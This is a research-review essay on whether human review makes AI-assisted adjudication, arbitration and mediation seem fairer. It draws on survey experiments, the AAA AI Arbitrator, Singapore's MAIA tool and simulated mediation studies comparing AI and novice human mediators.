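People who encounter a hybrid process may learn that a human makes the final decision but not how much the human checks. Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (2022) tested something close to this in *Humans versus machines* by putting short scenarios to about 3,900 members of a German survey panel. The panel's organisers had drawn members at random from the population and lent devices to some who had no computer or internet access, so the panel represents ordinary people better than a sample of Mechanical Turk workers does.

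The scenarios concerned banking, employment, early release from prison and support for unemployed people. In the hybrid version of the unemployment scenario, a program used data about a job seeker to recommend whether that person should receive support. Participants then read, "The final decision is made by the employee." They read nothing about how long the employee spent on the decision or how often the employee disagreed with the program.

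That sentence was enough for people, on average, to rate the hybrid process as fair as a mainly human one and fairer than a fully automated one. Their preference for a human was stronger in some settings than in others. The mainly human process also used a computer program, which supplied information but made no recommendation. Both processes therefore involved computer assistance, which may have made it easier for the hybrid to match the mainly human one.

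Demir and colleagues found much the same for a legal decision. Their 264 participants viewed a joint decision by a human and an AI much as they viewed a human judge's decision, but rated an AI judge lower. With a sample this small, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.65 points or more on a seven-point scale, assuming three equally sized groups and ratings that varied as much as in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment. The joint decision's true rating could therefore have been halfway between those of the human and AI judges without the experiment detecting a difference from the human judge.

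### Experiments in which the hybrid did worse

Fine and colleagues' overall results are less favourable to hybrids. Procedural justice scores averaged 3.44 for the judge who used expertise alone, 3.35 for the judge who combined expertise with AI, and 3.21 for the judge who relied fully on AI. The combination scored reliably lower than expertise alone, although the difference was less than a tenth of a point.

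The lowest score went to the version in which a human judge made the decision but contributed no independent judgement. With only this nominal human involvement, an AI decision was rated lower than one by a judge who used expertise. The experiment had no fully automated court, so it cannot show whether a nominal judge would be rated any higher than no judge.

The fairness scale probably understates how much people disliked this judge, because only one of its four questions was about the judge in the story and the other three were about judges in general. Participants also chose words to describe what they had read, such as "honesty" or "biased", and the researchers subtracted the number of negative words from the number of positive ones. The judge with expertise alone scored 7.20, the combination 5.59, and the fully reliant judge, who added nothing, only 1.41. One participant accepted judges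 using AI "as long as their own expertise and thoughts are the main reasonings".

*Procedural Justice and The Limits Of Explanations In Human-AI Decision-Making* (Merz, Shollo and Hopf, 2026) reports the worst result for hybrids, from an experiment on ethically sensitive decisions outside the courts. The experiment asked 224 people about decisions by a human, an AI system or both. The combination scored lower for procedural justice than either the human or the AI alone. Explanations raised ratings somewhat for all three, but the hybrid still scored lower than the others.

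Perceived benevolence, or how far people think the decision-maker means well, largely accounted for the difference. Merz and colleagues call discomfort with the ambiguity of joint human-AI decisions "Hybrid Dysphoria". People who cannot tell whether the human or the AI decided may find it hard to believe that anyone acted in good faith. If this is right, a hybrid process should do better when it is clear who does what. The sample is small and the result conflicts with several larger experiments, so it is a reason to test whether hybrid processes confuse people, not proof that people dislike them.

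Older studies also disagree. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making (2021)*, a systematic review, includes a study in which human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem fairer, but purely human decisions still ranked higher. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe an experiment by Simmons in which 600 people saw no difference in fairness between a bail judge who used a computer program and one who did not. They also describe a study by Nagtegaal in which public employees rated the fairness of decisions on complex tasks. A human and an algorithm together scored between the algorithm alone and the human alone, though the difference from the human alone was not reliable.

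A hybrid is thus usually rated fairer than a machine alone. Some studies have found it rated less fair than a human alone, others equally fair, and others fairer. Some of this variation must come from what researchers meant by a hybrid, which ranged from a judge who consults a tool to an official who seldom looks at the case.

### Why the two main studies disagree about review intensity

The sharpest conflict is between the 2026 court experiments, in which brief scrutiny was enough, and Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's earlier experiment, in which high involvement scored 0.36 points above low involvement. Both researchers also worked on the 2026 paper. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the 2026 experiments had nearly five times as many participants and would probably have detected a difference of 0.36, and the earlier experiment found the difference in three separate settings.

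The difference in wording is a better explanation. In the court experiments, low involvement meant that the judge reviewed the case briefly, whereas in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment it meant that the official analysed only some cases and left the rest to the algorithm.

Suppose one arbitration provider promises that an arbitrator will spend ten minutes on every AI draft, and another promises that an arbitrator will study the whole file in one case out of five. The two might need similar amounts of staff time, but most of the second provider's customers get no human review. People may care much more about whether someone looks at their case than about how long the review takes. If so, both sets of results would be correct. Researchers could test this by varying the share of cases reviewed and the length of each review separately in the same experiment.

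High involvement also differs from a thorough review of a recommendation. The official in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's study made a separate assessment, whereas a judge who carefully checks the algorithm's answer might not. For a prediction, two assessments could well seem more accurate than one, and beliefs about accuracy did explain part of the advantage. The benefit may be smaller in sentencing, where the law leaves room for judgement and there may be no single correct answer.

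The settings also differ in who does the reviewing. People may assume that even a hurried judge has the training and the duty to notice a serious problem, and be less sure of this with police officers or immigration officials. They would then need less proof that the judge had done the work. The policing results fit this idea, because a human officer working alone scored no better than a machine. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that police violence, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020, may have reduced trust in officers. Trust does not explain the school results, though, because people rated the human admissions board highly and still gave lower ratings when human involvement was low.

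The samples could matter too. Of Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants, 63% were men and more than three quarters had at least a four-year degree. Men, Republicans and people with more education gave higher fairness ratings. This could shift all the averages together, but it does not obviously explain a difference between high and low human involvement, since the researchers assigned the procedures at random and the result held when they adjusted for these characteristics.

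In both papers, each participant read about only one level of review. This shared design cannot explain why the results differ, but it affects how to interpret them. A person who reads only that a judge made a "brief" review has nothing to compare it with, and may take it to mean a few minutes or an hour. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants had a partial standard, because they read either that the decision would never rest on the algorithm alone or that it usually would.

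People draw finer distinctions when they see the options together. Barysė and Sarel used a scale for carrying out a judge's decision. At one step, the computer acted only after a human approved, and at the next, the human had a limited time to veto before the computer acted. Participants tended to prefer the steps with less automation. They were giving opinions about which arrangement would be fairest rather than rating a particular case, so their answers do not contradict the court experiments. But the answers suggest that people who seem indifferent to how thorough the review is may care about it when they can compare options.

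A party to a real dispute usually deals with one process at a time, so ratings of a single level of review are probably the better guide to first impressions. Parties are more likely to compare levels when they are choosing between providers, or when one of them finds a mistake the reviewer missed. A brief review may then look much worse than it did in the experiments.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked participants whether they would want the procedure if the decision affected them personally, and whether they would want it for the public. The answers did not seem to differ. This is mildly reassuring about the use of observers, although the participants only imagined losses such as that of a school place.

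### What the reviewer seems to supply

These results weaken the explanation that the fairness gap arises mainly because machines neglect the details of a case. If that were so, a brief human review should help little, but in the court experiments it was enough. Doubts about thoroughness could still explain the gap only if participants thought a judge can consider a case properly in a short time. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results are more compatible with thoroughness mattering, since people rewarded the official who analysed every case.

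Perceived accuracy also explains less of the fairness gap than the 2022 experiment suggested. It helps explain why people like a human and an algorithm together, but participants in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment disliked the machine without thinking it much less accurate. An institution could therefore convince people that its system makes few mistakes without convincing them that it is fair.

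The need to be heard cannot be the whole explanation either. In Kern and colleagues' scenarios, the process seemed as fair as a mainly human one when the employee received a recommendation and then decided, even though the scenarios did not mention a meeting with the person concerned. Observers may, however, undervalue a meeting that they would want if they were parties.

The remaining idea is that a human should have the power to decide and should answer for the result. This fits the findings that brief review succeeded and that one sentence about who makes the final decision had an effect. But in these experiments the same person reviewed the case, could change the result and was presumably responsible for it, so we cannot tell which of these mattered. Formal responsibility may not be enough, since Fine and colleagues' fully reliant judge had it and still scored lowest.

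The power to override the algorithm may matter by itself. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach told participants in the machine-only group that no human could override the algorithm, and some of that group's low rating may have been a reaction to this statement rather than to automation. Their low-involvement official rarely analysed a case but could always step in, and this might explain part of the improvement.

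If people want a safeguard against a wrong decision, an appeal might work as well as human review before the decision. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness (2025)* cites a study in which the ability to contest a decision contributed to perceived procedural fairness, while human oversight had no detectable effect. That is only one study, and most of the experiments above found that a human helps. But an appeal, unlike a behind-the-scenes review, gives the affected person some control over when a human looks at the case.

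## Do the findings hold in mediation, where the parties decide for themselves?

The findings about judges and arbitrators probably hold only partly in mediation. In the main experiment on the question, people were sceptical of AI mediation at first. After going through it, they often rated AI-written settlement plans as fairer than human-written ones, and using AI made no clear difference to whether they would accept a plan. A human reviewer at the end of a mediation therefore has little room to make the plan more acceptable. A human may matter more at the start, because people who have not tried AI mediation are warier of it, and some would accept it only with human oversight.

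### The parties already have a veto

In the court experiments, only a judge could overrule the algorithm. In mediation, either party can reject its proposal.

This veto could serve several of the purposes for which people may want a human reviewer. A party can use it to block a wrong result, and still has recourse afterwards, whether by going to court, complaining to the sales platform or dropping the matter. The veto also shifts responsibility to the parties, since a seller who agrees to a poor deal chose it, no matter who drafted it. If people dislike robot judges mainly because nobody can stop them, an AI mediator should bother them much less, even without a human reviewer.

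In their review of research on AI in law, Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy give some support to this idea. They identify control over the outcome as one factor that helps explain why people welcome AI in some settings and reject it in others.

The veto protects a party less when refusing is expensive. Suing over a jersey would cost more than the jersey is worth, so a buyer who rejects the only proposal may end up with nothing. The veto also does little for a party who cannot tell that an offer is poor. If this argument is right, a human reviewer adds least when the parties are well informed and have a good alternative to settling.

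### Mediation also depends on trust in the neutral

A human may matter more in mediation than in court, because a mediator relies on what the parties are willing to say, while a judge can rule even if one side distrusts the court.

The seller in the jersey dispute, for example, might not admit to a machine that the bad review matters more than the money. The machine's proposals would then probably be worse, because they would be based on less information. Fairness ratings might not reveal the problem, because neither party would know what deal they had missed.

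The research that Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy review suggests this is a real concern. People tend to value AI for accuracy, consistency and impartiality, and humans for empathy and for giving them a chance to be heard. A judge needs all of these, but a mediator cannot impose a decision and so relies heavily on empathy and listening. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy caution that much of the research predates advanced language models, which convey empathy better than older software did.

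The two arguments could both be right, because they partly concern different effects. Control over the outcome should affect how people react to a proposal, while trust in the mediator should affect whether they enter the process and how openly they speak. The arguments also favour different human roles. If trust is what matters, the human should lead or co-lead the mediation rather than approve a finished draft.

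### An early test with mediation and arbitration side by side

Because Sela covered both mediation and arbitration, each run by software or by humans, the 2018 experiment can test the argument about control directly. The quantity of interest is a difference between two gaps:

(human arbitrator − software arbitrator) − (human mediator − software mediator)

If the parties' veto makes a human less necessary, the gap should be larger in arbitration, making the result positive. If mediation depends more on trust in a person, the result should be negative. A result near zero would suggest that findings about arbitrators apply fairly well to mediators.

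The article's abstract does not give the direction of the differences. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy cite the experiment as evidence that attitudes to AI depend on control over the outcome, which suggests that the two gaps differed, but they do not say how. The experiment's main strength is that participants had been through the process they were asked about. It did not include a process in which a human and software worked together. Its software also predates large language models, so the results may have little bearing on a mediator that can hold a conversation.

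### Park's experiment on court-annexed mediation

The most informative experiment so far is Park's (2026) study of court-annexed mediation, *Mediating under the Shadow of AI*. In this kind of mediation, the parties to a lawsuit try to settle with a mediator's help, and the court can still decide the case if they fail.

The experiment ran online with 1,000 people in South Korea. They took part in a mediation process and reviewed a settlement proposal, but had no lawsuit of their own at stake.

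Park separated two jobs that AI could do. One is procedural, where a chatbot acts as the mediator. The other is substantive, where AI writes the settlement plan. Splitting the work this way allows four combinations:

| Who mediates | Who writes the plan | Type of process |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | Human only |
| Human | AI | Hybrid |
| Chatbot | Human | Hybrid |
| Chatbot | AI | AI only |

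Participants were very sceptical of AI mediation at first, but much less so once they had experienced the process and seen the proposal. They also rated AI-written plans as significantly fairer and more accurate than human-written ones, which is the reverse of the usual finding about judges.

The better ratings did not clearly make people more willing to settle. According to a conference abstract on the same experiment, *Mediating under the Shadow of AI* (2025), neither the chatbot nor the AI-written plan significantly changed participants' willingness to accept the plan or their satisfaction with the mediation.

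The 2026 summary adds a finding that seems to conflict with this. It reports that perceptions of fairness and accuracy "fully mediated" acceptance and satisfaction. The phrase refers to mediation analysis, the statistical technique, which splits the effect of AI into two parts:

total effect on acceptance = (effect of AI on perceived fairness × effect of perceived fairness on acceptance) + direct effect

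Full mediation means that the analysis found no direct effect beyond the path through people's perceptions. The total effect can still be too small to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI-written plan raised perceived fairness by 0.3 points, and each extra point of perceived fairness raised willingness to accept by 0.4 points. The plan would then raise willingness by only 0.12 points.

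An experiment of this size could easily miss that. If about 500 people saw each kind of plan and answered on a seven-point scale, and their answers varied as much as in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, Park could reliably detect only differences of about a quarter of a point or more. The lack of a significant effect therefore rules out a large loss of acceptance from using AI, but not a small loss or gain.

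As in the bail experiment, it is uncertain whether people's beliefs affect their acceptance. Liking the terms of a settlement may lead someone both to call it fair and to accept it, even if believing it is fair doesn't affect their decision.

The drop in scepticism may also have more than one cause. The chatbot may have worked better than people expected, or they may have been relieved that the proposal was reasonable. People might also grow more comfortable with a human mediator during a session, in which case some of the change would have nothing to do with AI.

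### What this means for adding a human

Park's participants were about as willing to accept a plan with AI as without it. Judging from this experiment, a human reviewer would have no large loss of acceptance to make up. An institution that adds a reviewer only to increase acceptance of AI-written proposals may therefore be spending money unnecessarily.

A human signature could even reduce the AI plan's advantage, depending on why people preferred the plan.

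People may have liked the AI's plans because they were better, perhaps covering more of the issues or explaining the terms more clearly. A human who approved such a plan unchanged would do no harm, but one who rewrote it might make it worse. Alternatively, people may have liked the plans because they knew AI had written them, perhaps because they saw a machine as having no stake in the dispute. A human who visibly took over the plan would then weaken that appeal. Comparing identical plans under different labels would separate these explanations, but it is unclear from the abstracts whether the human and AI plans had the same content.

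An experiment on a related task also supports the idea that the AI wrote better plans. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy describe a study by Tessler and colleagues in which an AI system wrote statements of common ground for groups divided over political issues. Participants consistently preferred these to statements by trained humans, and outside experts rated them as clearer, more informative and fairer. Finding common ground is similar to drafting a settlement, although nobody in those groups had to pay the other side.

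They also discuss an experiment by Schneiders and colleagues on legal advice. People who did not know who had written the advice were more willing to act on a language model's than on a lawyer's. According to Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, people who knew the source relied more on the lawyer. In that setting, knowing the source outweighed the advantage of the AI's text. If Park's participants knew which plans came from AI, as the study's focus on public reactions to AI suggests, that knowledge did not outweigh the AI's advantage there.

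Park's results also suggest that people may respond differently to explanations when a human signs the proposal. The experiment tested global explanations, which describe the general rules behind a proposal, and local explanations, which give reasons specific to the case. Global explanations made people see the proposal as more accurate and accept it more readily, but only when the mediator was a chatbot. Local explanations backfired when a human had written the proposal.

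This is almost the opposite of what Henning and Langenbach found with administrative notices in Germany, where individual reasons made signed decisions seem fairer. The results may differ because those notices involved no opposing party. If a human mediator tells the seller that the refund is high because the listing was unclear, the seller may conclude that the mediator has sided with the buyer. People might take the same explanation less personally if it came from software.

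If so, an AI-written plan could become less acceptable when a human signs it and adds reasons about the case. Park did not test this arrangement, and the results on explanations are less certain than the main ones because dividing 1,000 people among four combinations and two kinds of explanation leaves at most about 125 in each group.

Park measured how accurate people thought the AI's plans were, not whether the terms matched what a court would have ordered or what each side needed, so none of this shows that the plans were good. If people trust AI-written plans more than human ones, they may check them less carefully, and a veto protects only those who use it. A reviewer could still help catch bad terms, even if review doesn't increase acceptance.

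### What people want before they begin

Park's participants became less sceptical by going through the mediation, but in practice a party who distrusts AI may never start it. The views of people who have not yet tried AI mediation are therefore the best guide to who would enter it.

Choi, in *Using AI in My Disputes?*, asked potential clients how they felt about mediators using AI. The study combined 12 interviews with a survey of 152 people. It drew on the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, a standard model in which people's willingness to use a tool depends partly on how well they expect it to perform. Choi identified three influences on acceptance:

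- which part of the mediation the AI would help with
- how well people expected the AI to do that particular task
- whether they trusted the mediator to use AI responsibly.

People were more willing to accept AI in preparation than during the sessions. In the jersey dispute, the mediator might use AI to summarise the listing, the order and the messages before meeting anyone, or might, during a session, read out a reply the software has just suggested. Similarly, Barysė and Sarel found that people wanted more automation for gathering information in a court case than for deciding it. The result also fits the argument about trust, because the session is when the parties disclose sensitive information and watch how the mediator reacts.

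Most studies of hybrids test whether a human makes up for people's doubts about AI. Choi's respondents instead judged whether a human mediator's use of AI would be acceptable, and their trust in the mediator influenced their answers. A trusted mediator may make the AI acceptable, but careless use of AI could damage that trust, for example if parties learned that the mediator had put their confidential messages into a public chatbot.

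Choi's survey measured stated attitudes. It had only 152 respondents, so a percentage could easily be off by eight points. It also covered only human-led mediation, so it cannot show how many respondents would accept an AI mediator working alone.

For *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 488 people in Germany in June 2025, with quotas for age, gender and education. Respondents read a story about a tenant and a landlord who each consult an AI tool about their rights. The two fail to agree and go to court, where another AI tool handles the conflict without a human judge.

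Kieslich and colleagues call this last step legal mediation, but it lies between mediation and adjudication. The AI takes a judge's place, reads both sides' documents and proposes a solution. They note that the result could range from a non-binding recommendation to a binding decision. Some respondents may therefore have been thinking of a ruling the tenant could not refuse.

Even so, people agreed slightly that the benefits of AI mediation outweighed the risks, with an average of 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5. The average for using AI to get legal advice was almost the same, at 3.29, although one might have expected much more concern about an AI that replaces a judge than about one that answers questions. The story involved a fairly ordinary rental dispute, so the result might not extend to a custody case.

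Respondents also described the risks and benefits in their own words. For mediation, they most often mentioned the risk that the AI would make errors, followed by the lack of a human element, such as empathy. The main benefits they named were saving time and money. A few saw the absence of a human as an advantage because it would spare them the emotional pressure of appearing before a judge.

When respondents weighed these risks against the benefits, their views ranged from rejecting AI to preferring it. Some would accept AI only with human oversight. One wanted lawyers in the background, and another wanted a human to check the AI's work first. A third thought AI could help people settle out of court, but said that in court proceedings "it is ultimately the judge who must decide".

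This last answer is close to the argument about party control, because the respondent accepted AI where the parties could still refuse and wanted a human where they could not. But it is only one answer, and Kieslich and colleagues did not count how many people held each view. They also analysed the explanations for legal advice and mediation together, so some of the demands for oversight may concern advice. The survey shows that some people make oversight a condition of accepting AI, but not how much oversight would satisfy them.

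People who thought AI recommendations were fair and trustworthy were more likely to think that the benefits of AI mediation outweighed the risks. Each extra point on the five-point scale of perceived AI fairness was associated with a rise of about 0.31 points in acceptance. Whether people thought the German legal system was fair made no detectable difference, so their views on AI mediation do not seem to have come from trust or distrust of judges. All the measured factors together explained only about 11% of the variation in acceptance.

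Professionals may be harder to persuade than the public. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy cite a survey by Eidenmueller and colleagues in which dispute resolution professionals strongly supported an online platform for communicating with the court and the other side (average rating 3.94). The average rating for using AI to help handle and decide cases was 2.18, which they describe as weak opposition. Lawyers often advise clients on whether to mediate, so their doubts could keep parties out of a process they would otherwise have tried.

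Starting a voluntary mediation is also harder than these individual ratings suggest, because both sides must agree to it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 70% of people would accept an AI mediator and that the two parties' views are unrelated. Both sides would then accept in only 49% of disputes. If adding a human raised individual acceptance to 85%, both would accept in about 72%. A human who makes no difference to the final settlement could therefore still make many more mediations possible. The benefit would be smaller where a court or platform requires the parties to mediate.

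### No experiment compares all three arrangements

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned disputants among a human mediator, an AI mediator and a hybrid in which a human reviews the AI's work or co-leads the mediation. Hale and Gratch tested AI and human mediators separately. Park's design comes closest because it allows for a human mediator with an AI-written plan, but the human and the AI do separate jobs and nobody checks the AI's work.

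Two registered studies could add evidence on parts of this question. In *An experiment on algorithmic mediation*, Dinc, Kesten and Ozyurt (2026) plan to recruit 480 people, who will each bargain for ten rounds. The points they earn will affect their pay. Half will use an algorithmic mediator that follows fixed rules, and the other half will exchange offers directly. Some participants in each half will see cues to the other person's gender.

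The researchers want to know whether the algorithm narrows or widens the gap between men's and women's results. They point to evidence that the informality of mediation can disadvantage less powerful parties. This suggests that a human may not always make mediation fairer, since a human mediator can notice a party's gender or ethnicity and react to it.

The experiment will record what people demand, whether they reach a deal and how fair they think the process is. The registration lists no results, and the study is due to run until the end of March 2027. The study has no human mediator, so it can show how an algorithm compares with direct bargaining, but not what a human would add. The registration describes random assignment for gender visibility and for each person's fallback option, but not for whether people use the algorithm or bargain directly. If the researchers do not randomise that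 too, differences between the people in the two groups could affect the comparison.

The other study, *Using AI in Small-loan Mediation*, involves real parties. Huang, Liu and Tang (2024) registered a field experiment with a mediation centre in China covering 5,000 cases of unpaid loans, typically for less than $10,000. The human mediator would receive a report before each session with the AI's estimate of the chance of a settlement in a random half of the cases, and no report in the rest.

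With 2,500 cases in each group, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about four percentage points in the settlement rate if about half the cases settle. The planned intervention ended in March 2025, but the registry lists no results. The experiment's outcomes are time spent, number of sessions, settlements and debt collected, but not how fair the borrowers thought the process was. A higher settlement rate could mean that mediators found better solutions, or that they pressed harder in cases the AI marked as likely to settle.

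The table shows which arrangements each study includes.

| Study | Who takes part | Human alone | AI or software alone | Human and AI together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sela | Disputants in a study | Yes | Yes | No |
| Park | People in an online mediation exercise | Yes | Yes | Separate jobs, with no human review |
| Dinc and colleagues | People bargaining for pay | No | Yes | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Real parties to loan disputes | Yes | No | Mediator sees an AI prediction |

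Comparing human mediators with AI mediators can show whether there is a gap in acceptance that a hybrid could close, and comparing human mediators with and without AI can show whether the tool changes their results. Neither comparison can show what happens when an institution adds a human to an AI mediator. Combining results from different studies does not solve this, because the disputes, software and people differ.

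Park's experiment may already partly answer this question. Comparing ratings of AI-written plans between sessions run by a human mediator and sessions run by a chatbot would show what having a human mediator adds. The published abstracts report the effects of the chatbot and of the AI-written plan, but not how the four combinations of mediator and plan ranked.

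## What does the human change when AI does part of the work?

A human neutral can correct an AI system's mistakes, but can also miss them or spoil good work. Two institutions already run hybrid processes for real parties, and their published descriptions cover what the human may change but not how often the human changes it. Evidence about what people do in practice comes mostly from simulated disputes with untrained mediators and from studies of judges who received algorithmic advice. It suggests that the human's effect depends on skill and attention, and that the human can make the result worse.

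### An arbitrator who revises an AI draft

The American Arbitration Association, or AAA, launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025. At first AAA offered it only for construction disputes, but it now covers commercial disputes as well. A case must have two parties and rest on documents alone, and both parties must opt in. If either declines, the case goes to ordinary arbitration. The process, as AAA's *AI Arbitrator* describes it, runs as follows:

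1. Each party submits its claims and arguments, with evidence and legal authority.
2. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties confirm or edit the summaries.
3. The AI writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline and the key issues, and the parties add comments for the arbitrator.
4. The AI summarises the key issues for the arbitrator, who can edit them.
5. The AI analyses those issues, and the arbitrator can give feedback on the analysis.
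6. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator reviews it, revises it if necessary and issues it.

The arbitrator therefore has two chances to intervene before a draft award exists, and these may matter more than the final review. If the AI leaves out an issue at step 4, the analysis and the draft will probably leave it out too, and a reader of the finished award may not notice.

The parties check the facts, which they know best. A builder, for example, would notice a wrong completion date in the summary. But the parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award. If the AI misreads a contract clause at step 5, only the arbitrator can catch the mistake before the award becomes binding.

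AAA reports that early construction cases finished 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports a more optimistic AAA figure, that case time can fall 40–50%, from 60–75 days to 30–45. Neither figure shows how long arbitrators spend on review. The savings could come from software organising documents faster, arbitrators reading less, or both.

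AAA's description of the tool includes these savings but not the number of cases or how often arbitrators change a draft. The law firm Travers Smith has suggested that parties would want to know whether the human confirmed or overturned the AI's decision in each case. *The AI Arbitrator* (May 2026), an article on AAA's website, responds to the fear that arbitrators will rubber-stamp drafts with the hope that they will be "extra vigilant" because they know they are part of an important experiment. They may well be vigilant in the first few cases, but the work will feel less like an experiment by the hundredth. AAA also trains its arbitrators to oversee the tool, which could have a more lasting effect.

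### A mediator who prepares with AI

The Singapore International Mediation Centre uses AI for a smaller part of the work. Its 2024 tool, MAIA (Mediation AI Assistant), mainly helps people prepare. According to *AI and Mediation* (McLaughlin, 2026), it produces chronologies, lists of the people involved, summaries of long files, and tables showing where the parties agree and differ. It can also draft an initial settlement agreement for the parties' lawyers to revise. It uses only documents that the parties upload, and professionals check everything it produces before anyone relies on it.

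In the jersey dispute, such a table might show that both sides agree the parcel arrived but disagree about what the listing promised. The mediator would then run the session without MAIA, which does not intervene in sessions or assess emotions.

The human does much more here than in the AI Arbitrator, but the tool's documents can still influence the mediation. A mediator who prepares from a table that omits the reviews may spend the session on the refund. To check for omissions, the mediator has to go back to the original documents, which is part of the work the tool is supposed to save.

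Some of MAIA's tasks probably need closer checking than others. McLaughlin cites a February 2025 benchmark in which the best AI tool scored 77.2% on summarising documents, against 50.3% for lawyers. Lawyers did better at marking up and revising contracts, with 79.7% against 65.0%. AI models have improved since then, so the exact figures are out of date. Still, the lawyers' higher score on contracts was a reason to have them revise the draft settlements, where a badly worded clause could start a new dispute.

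McLaughlin also raises a harder case, in which the AI generates a settlement structure and the mediator presents it to the parties without material change. The AI has then moved from preparing the mediation to shaping its result. The mediator still leads the session but has only nominal involvement in the terms.

### AI mediators against untrained people

Neither institution's description shows what would have happened without the human or without the AI. Simulated disputes allow some such comparisons, mainly between an AI mediator and a human one.

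In Hale and Gratch's jersey experiment, the type of mediator made no significant difference to how many disputes ended in a walkaway, but the experiment was too small to rule one out. A rough calculation from the counts suggests that, compared with an untrained human mediator, the AI could have led to anywhere from 30 fewer walkaways per 100 disputes to 8 more.

The mediators differed much more clearly in what they wrote. After each message from the buyer or seller, the mediator could step in or stay silent. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of these opportunities, and the humans at 7%. The AI stepped in only slightly more often than the humans, about 7.1 times per dispute compared with 6.2, so the difference came mainly from its messages containing more.

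One AI message offered two packages. In the first, the buyer would apologise, and the seller would remove or update the review and give a 20% store credit. In the second, the buyer would return the jersey at their own expense for a full refund, and both sides would post neutral updates. A human mediator wrote that "both the buyer and seller will have to make some compromises" but did not suggest any.

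Trade-offs are most useful when the two sides care about different things. Hale and Gratch asked sellers to divide 100 points among the refund, the two reviews and the apologies, and used these weights to score the outcome. The more the seller's priorities differed from the buyer's, the more points sellers with an AI mediator gained relative to those with a human one (p = .04). The evidence that the two sides gained more in total is slightly weaker (p = .056).

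After the AI mediator stepped in, negative emotion fell, and joy and compassion in the sellers' messages rose from 0.09 to 0.14 on the same scale from 0 to 1. However, a language model scored the emotions, and its scores agreed only moderately with people's judgements of anger (r = .58) and hardly at all with their judgements of fear (r = .03).

These results probably reflect the messages rather than attitudes to AI, because sellers with an AI mediator learned that the other parties were AI in a debrief after the session. They had also waited about five minutes before it began, as they might have for a person.

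Both the AI and the human mediators could see how much each side cared about each issue, which made their job much easier than usual. Mediators normally have to find this out, often in private, from people who may not want to reveal it. The experiment therefore could not detect any advantage human mediators may have in gaining people's confidence. A language model also played the buyer, so the mediator had only one side's feelings to calm.

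### Novices who acted like the model

A related study, *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* by Hale, Kim and colleagues, compared when a human and an AI would intervene, but the two did not work together. The researchers collected 98 jersey disputes in which people played all three roles, including an untrained mediator. They later removed the mediator's messages, asked GPT-4o, a language model, when it would have stepped in, and measured how closely the human's timing had matched the model's.

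The measure counts the interventions made so far by the human and by the model, takes the absolute difference between the two counts after each message, and adds up these differences to get a distance. A smaller distance means the model's interventions match the human's more closely. For example, if the human stepped in once, after message 3, and the model would have done so once, after message 5, the counts differ by one after messages 3 and 4 and are equal again after message 5, so the distance is 2.

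Disputants felt better about the outcome, the process, themselves and their relationship when the timing of the mediator's interventions was closer to the model's. In the half of disputes with the closer match, 11% ended in a walkaway, compared with 29% in the other half, though the statistical test for this relationship was inconclusive (p = .08). Disputes were significantly less likely to fail when the mediator's reasons for intervening, such as a deadlock or a misunderstanding, matched the model's more often (p = .013).

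None of these mediators received advice from the model, so the result doesn't show that mediators should follow it. Differences between the disputes could also explain the result. In a calm dispute, neither the human nor the model has much reason to step in, so the distance is close to zero, and the parties are likely to settle anyway. A bitter dispute has more interventions to disagree about and is less likely to settle. An earlier part of the study supports this explanation. An older model rated how much each dispute needed a mediator on a scale from 1 to 10, and its ratings averaged 5.51 for disputes that failed to settle and 3.16 for those that settled.

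Alternatively, the model's timing may resemble that of people who are better at mediating. If so, copying that timing might not help a weaker mediator who does not know what to say.

Even a causal effect would not show what a human adds to an AI. Someone who always does what the model would have done changes nothing. A human can improve on the model only by departing from it when it is wrong. Hale and colleagues measured similarity but did not identify which departures were improvements.

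The human mediators in both studies were also untrained. In March 2026, McLaughlin reported that no study had compared AI with a trained, professional mediator on any task. Hale and Gratch's experiment, which came out later that year, did not make that comparison either, and they write that professional use would require testing against trained mediators. McLaughlin's criticism includes Tessler and colleagues' study of political common ground, whose human mediators she describes as untrained volunteers, although Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy describe them as trained. Until someone compares AI with trained professionals, the results show that AI can outperform a beginner at some tasks, but not whether an experienced mediator who reviewed its messages would improve them.

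### What professional mediators expect to contribute

Interviews with professionals give some idea of what an experienced mediator might add. *MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 21 mediators, 16 in the United States and 5 in the United Arab Emirates, about their work and where AI might help. The mediators had an average of 13.6 years' experience.

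Sixteen of the 21 mediators were interested in an AI co-mediator that could support a session without taking it over. Ten wanted live help, such as note-taking or suggested questions, and eight wanted help drafting agreements, which one mediator said could take "as long as seven hours". Mediators may be more interested than their clients in using AI during sessions, since the potential clients in Choi's study preferred to have AI help with preparation.

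One attraction of AI is that it could provide assessments that a neutral person cannot. Sophie, a divorce mediator, explained that people sometimes overestimate how well they would do in court, and that she can't tell them so. She thought an AI's estimate of their chances could serve as a "second voice". The mediator would then keep the parties' trust partly by leaving the unwelcome message to the AI.

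Another mediator, Lina, had a case in which an AI suggested a settlement figure, the parties anchored on it, and the negotiation stalled. In the lease dispute that the Program on Negotiation describes, ChatGPT's figure may have helped because the mediator kept it secret. These are only two anecdotes, but they suggest that a mediator can make a real difference by deciding whether and when the parties see an AI's suggestion.

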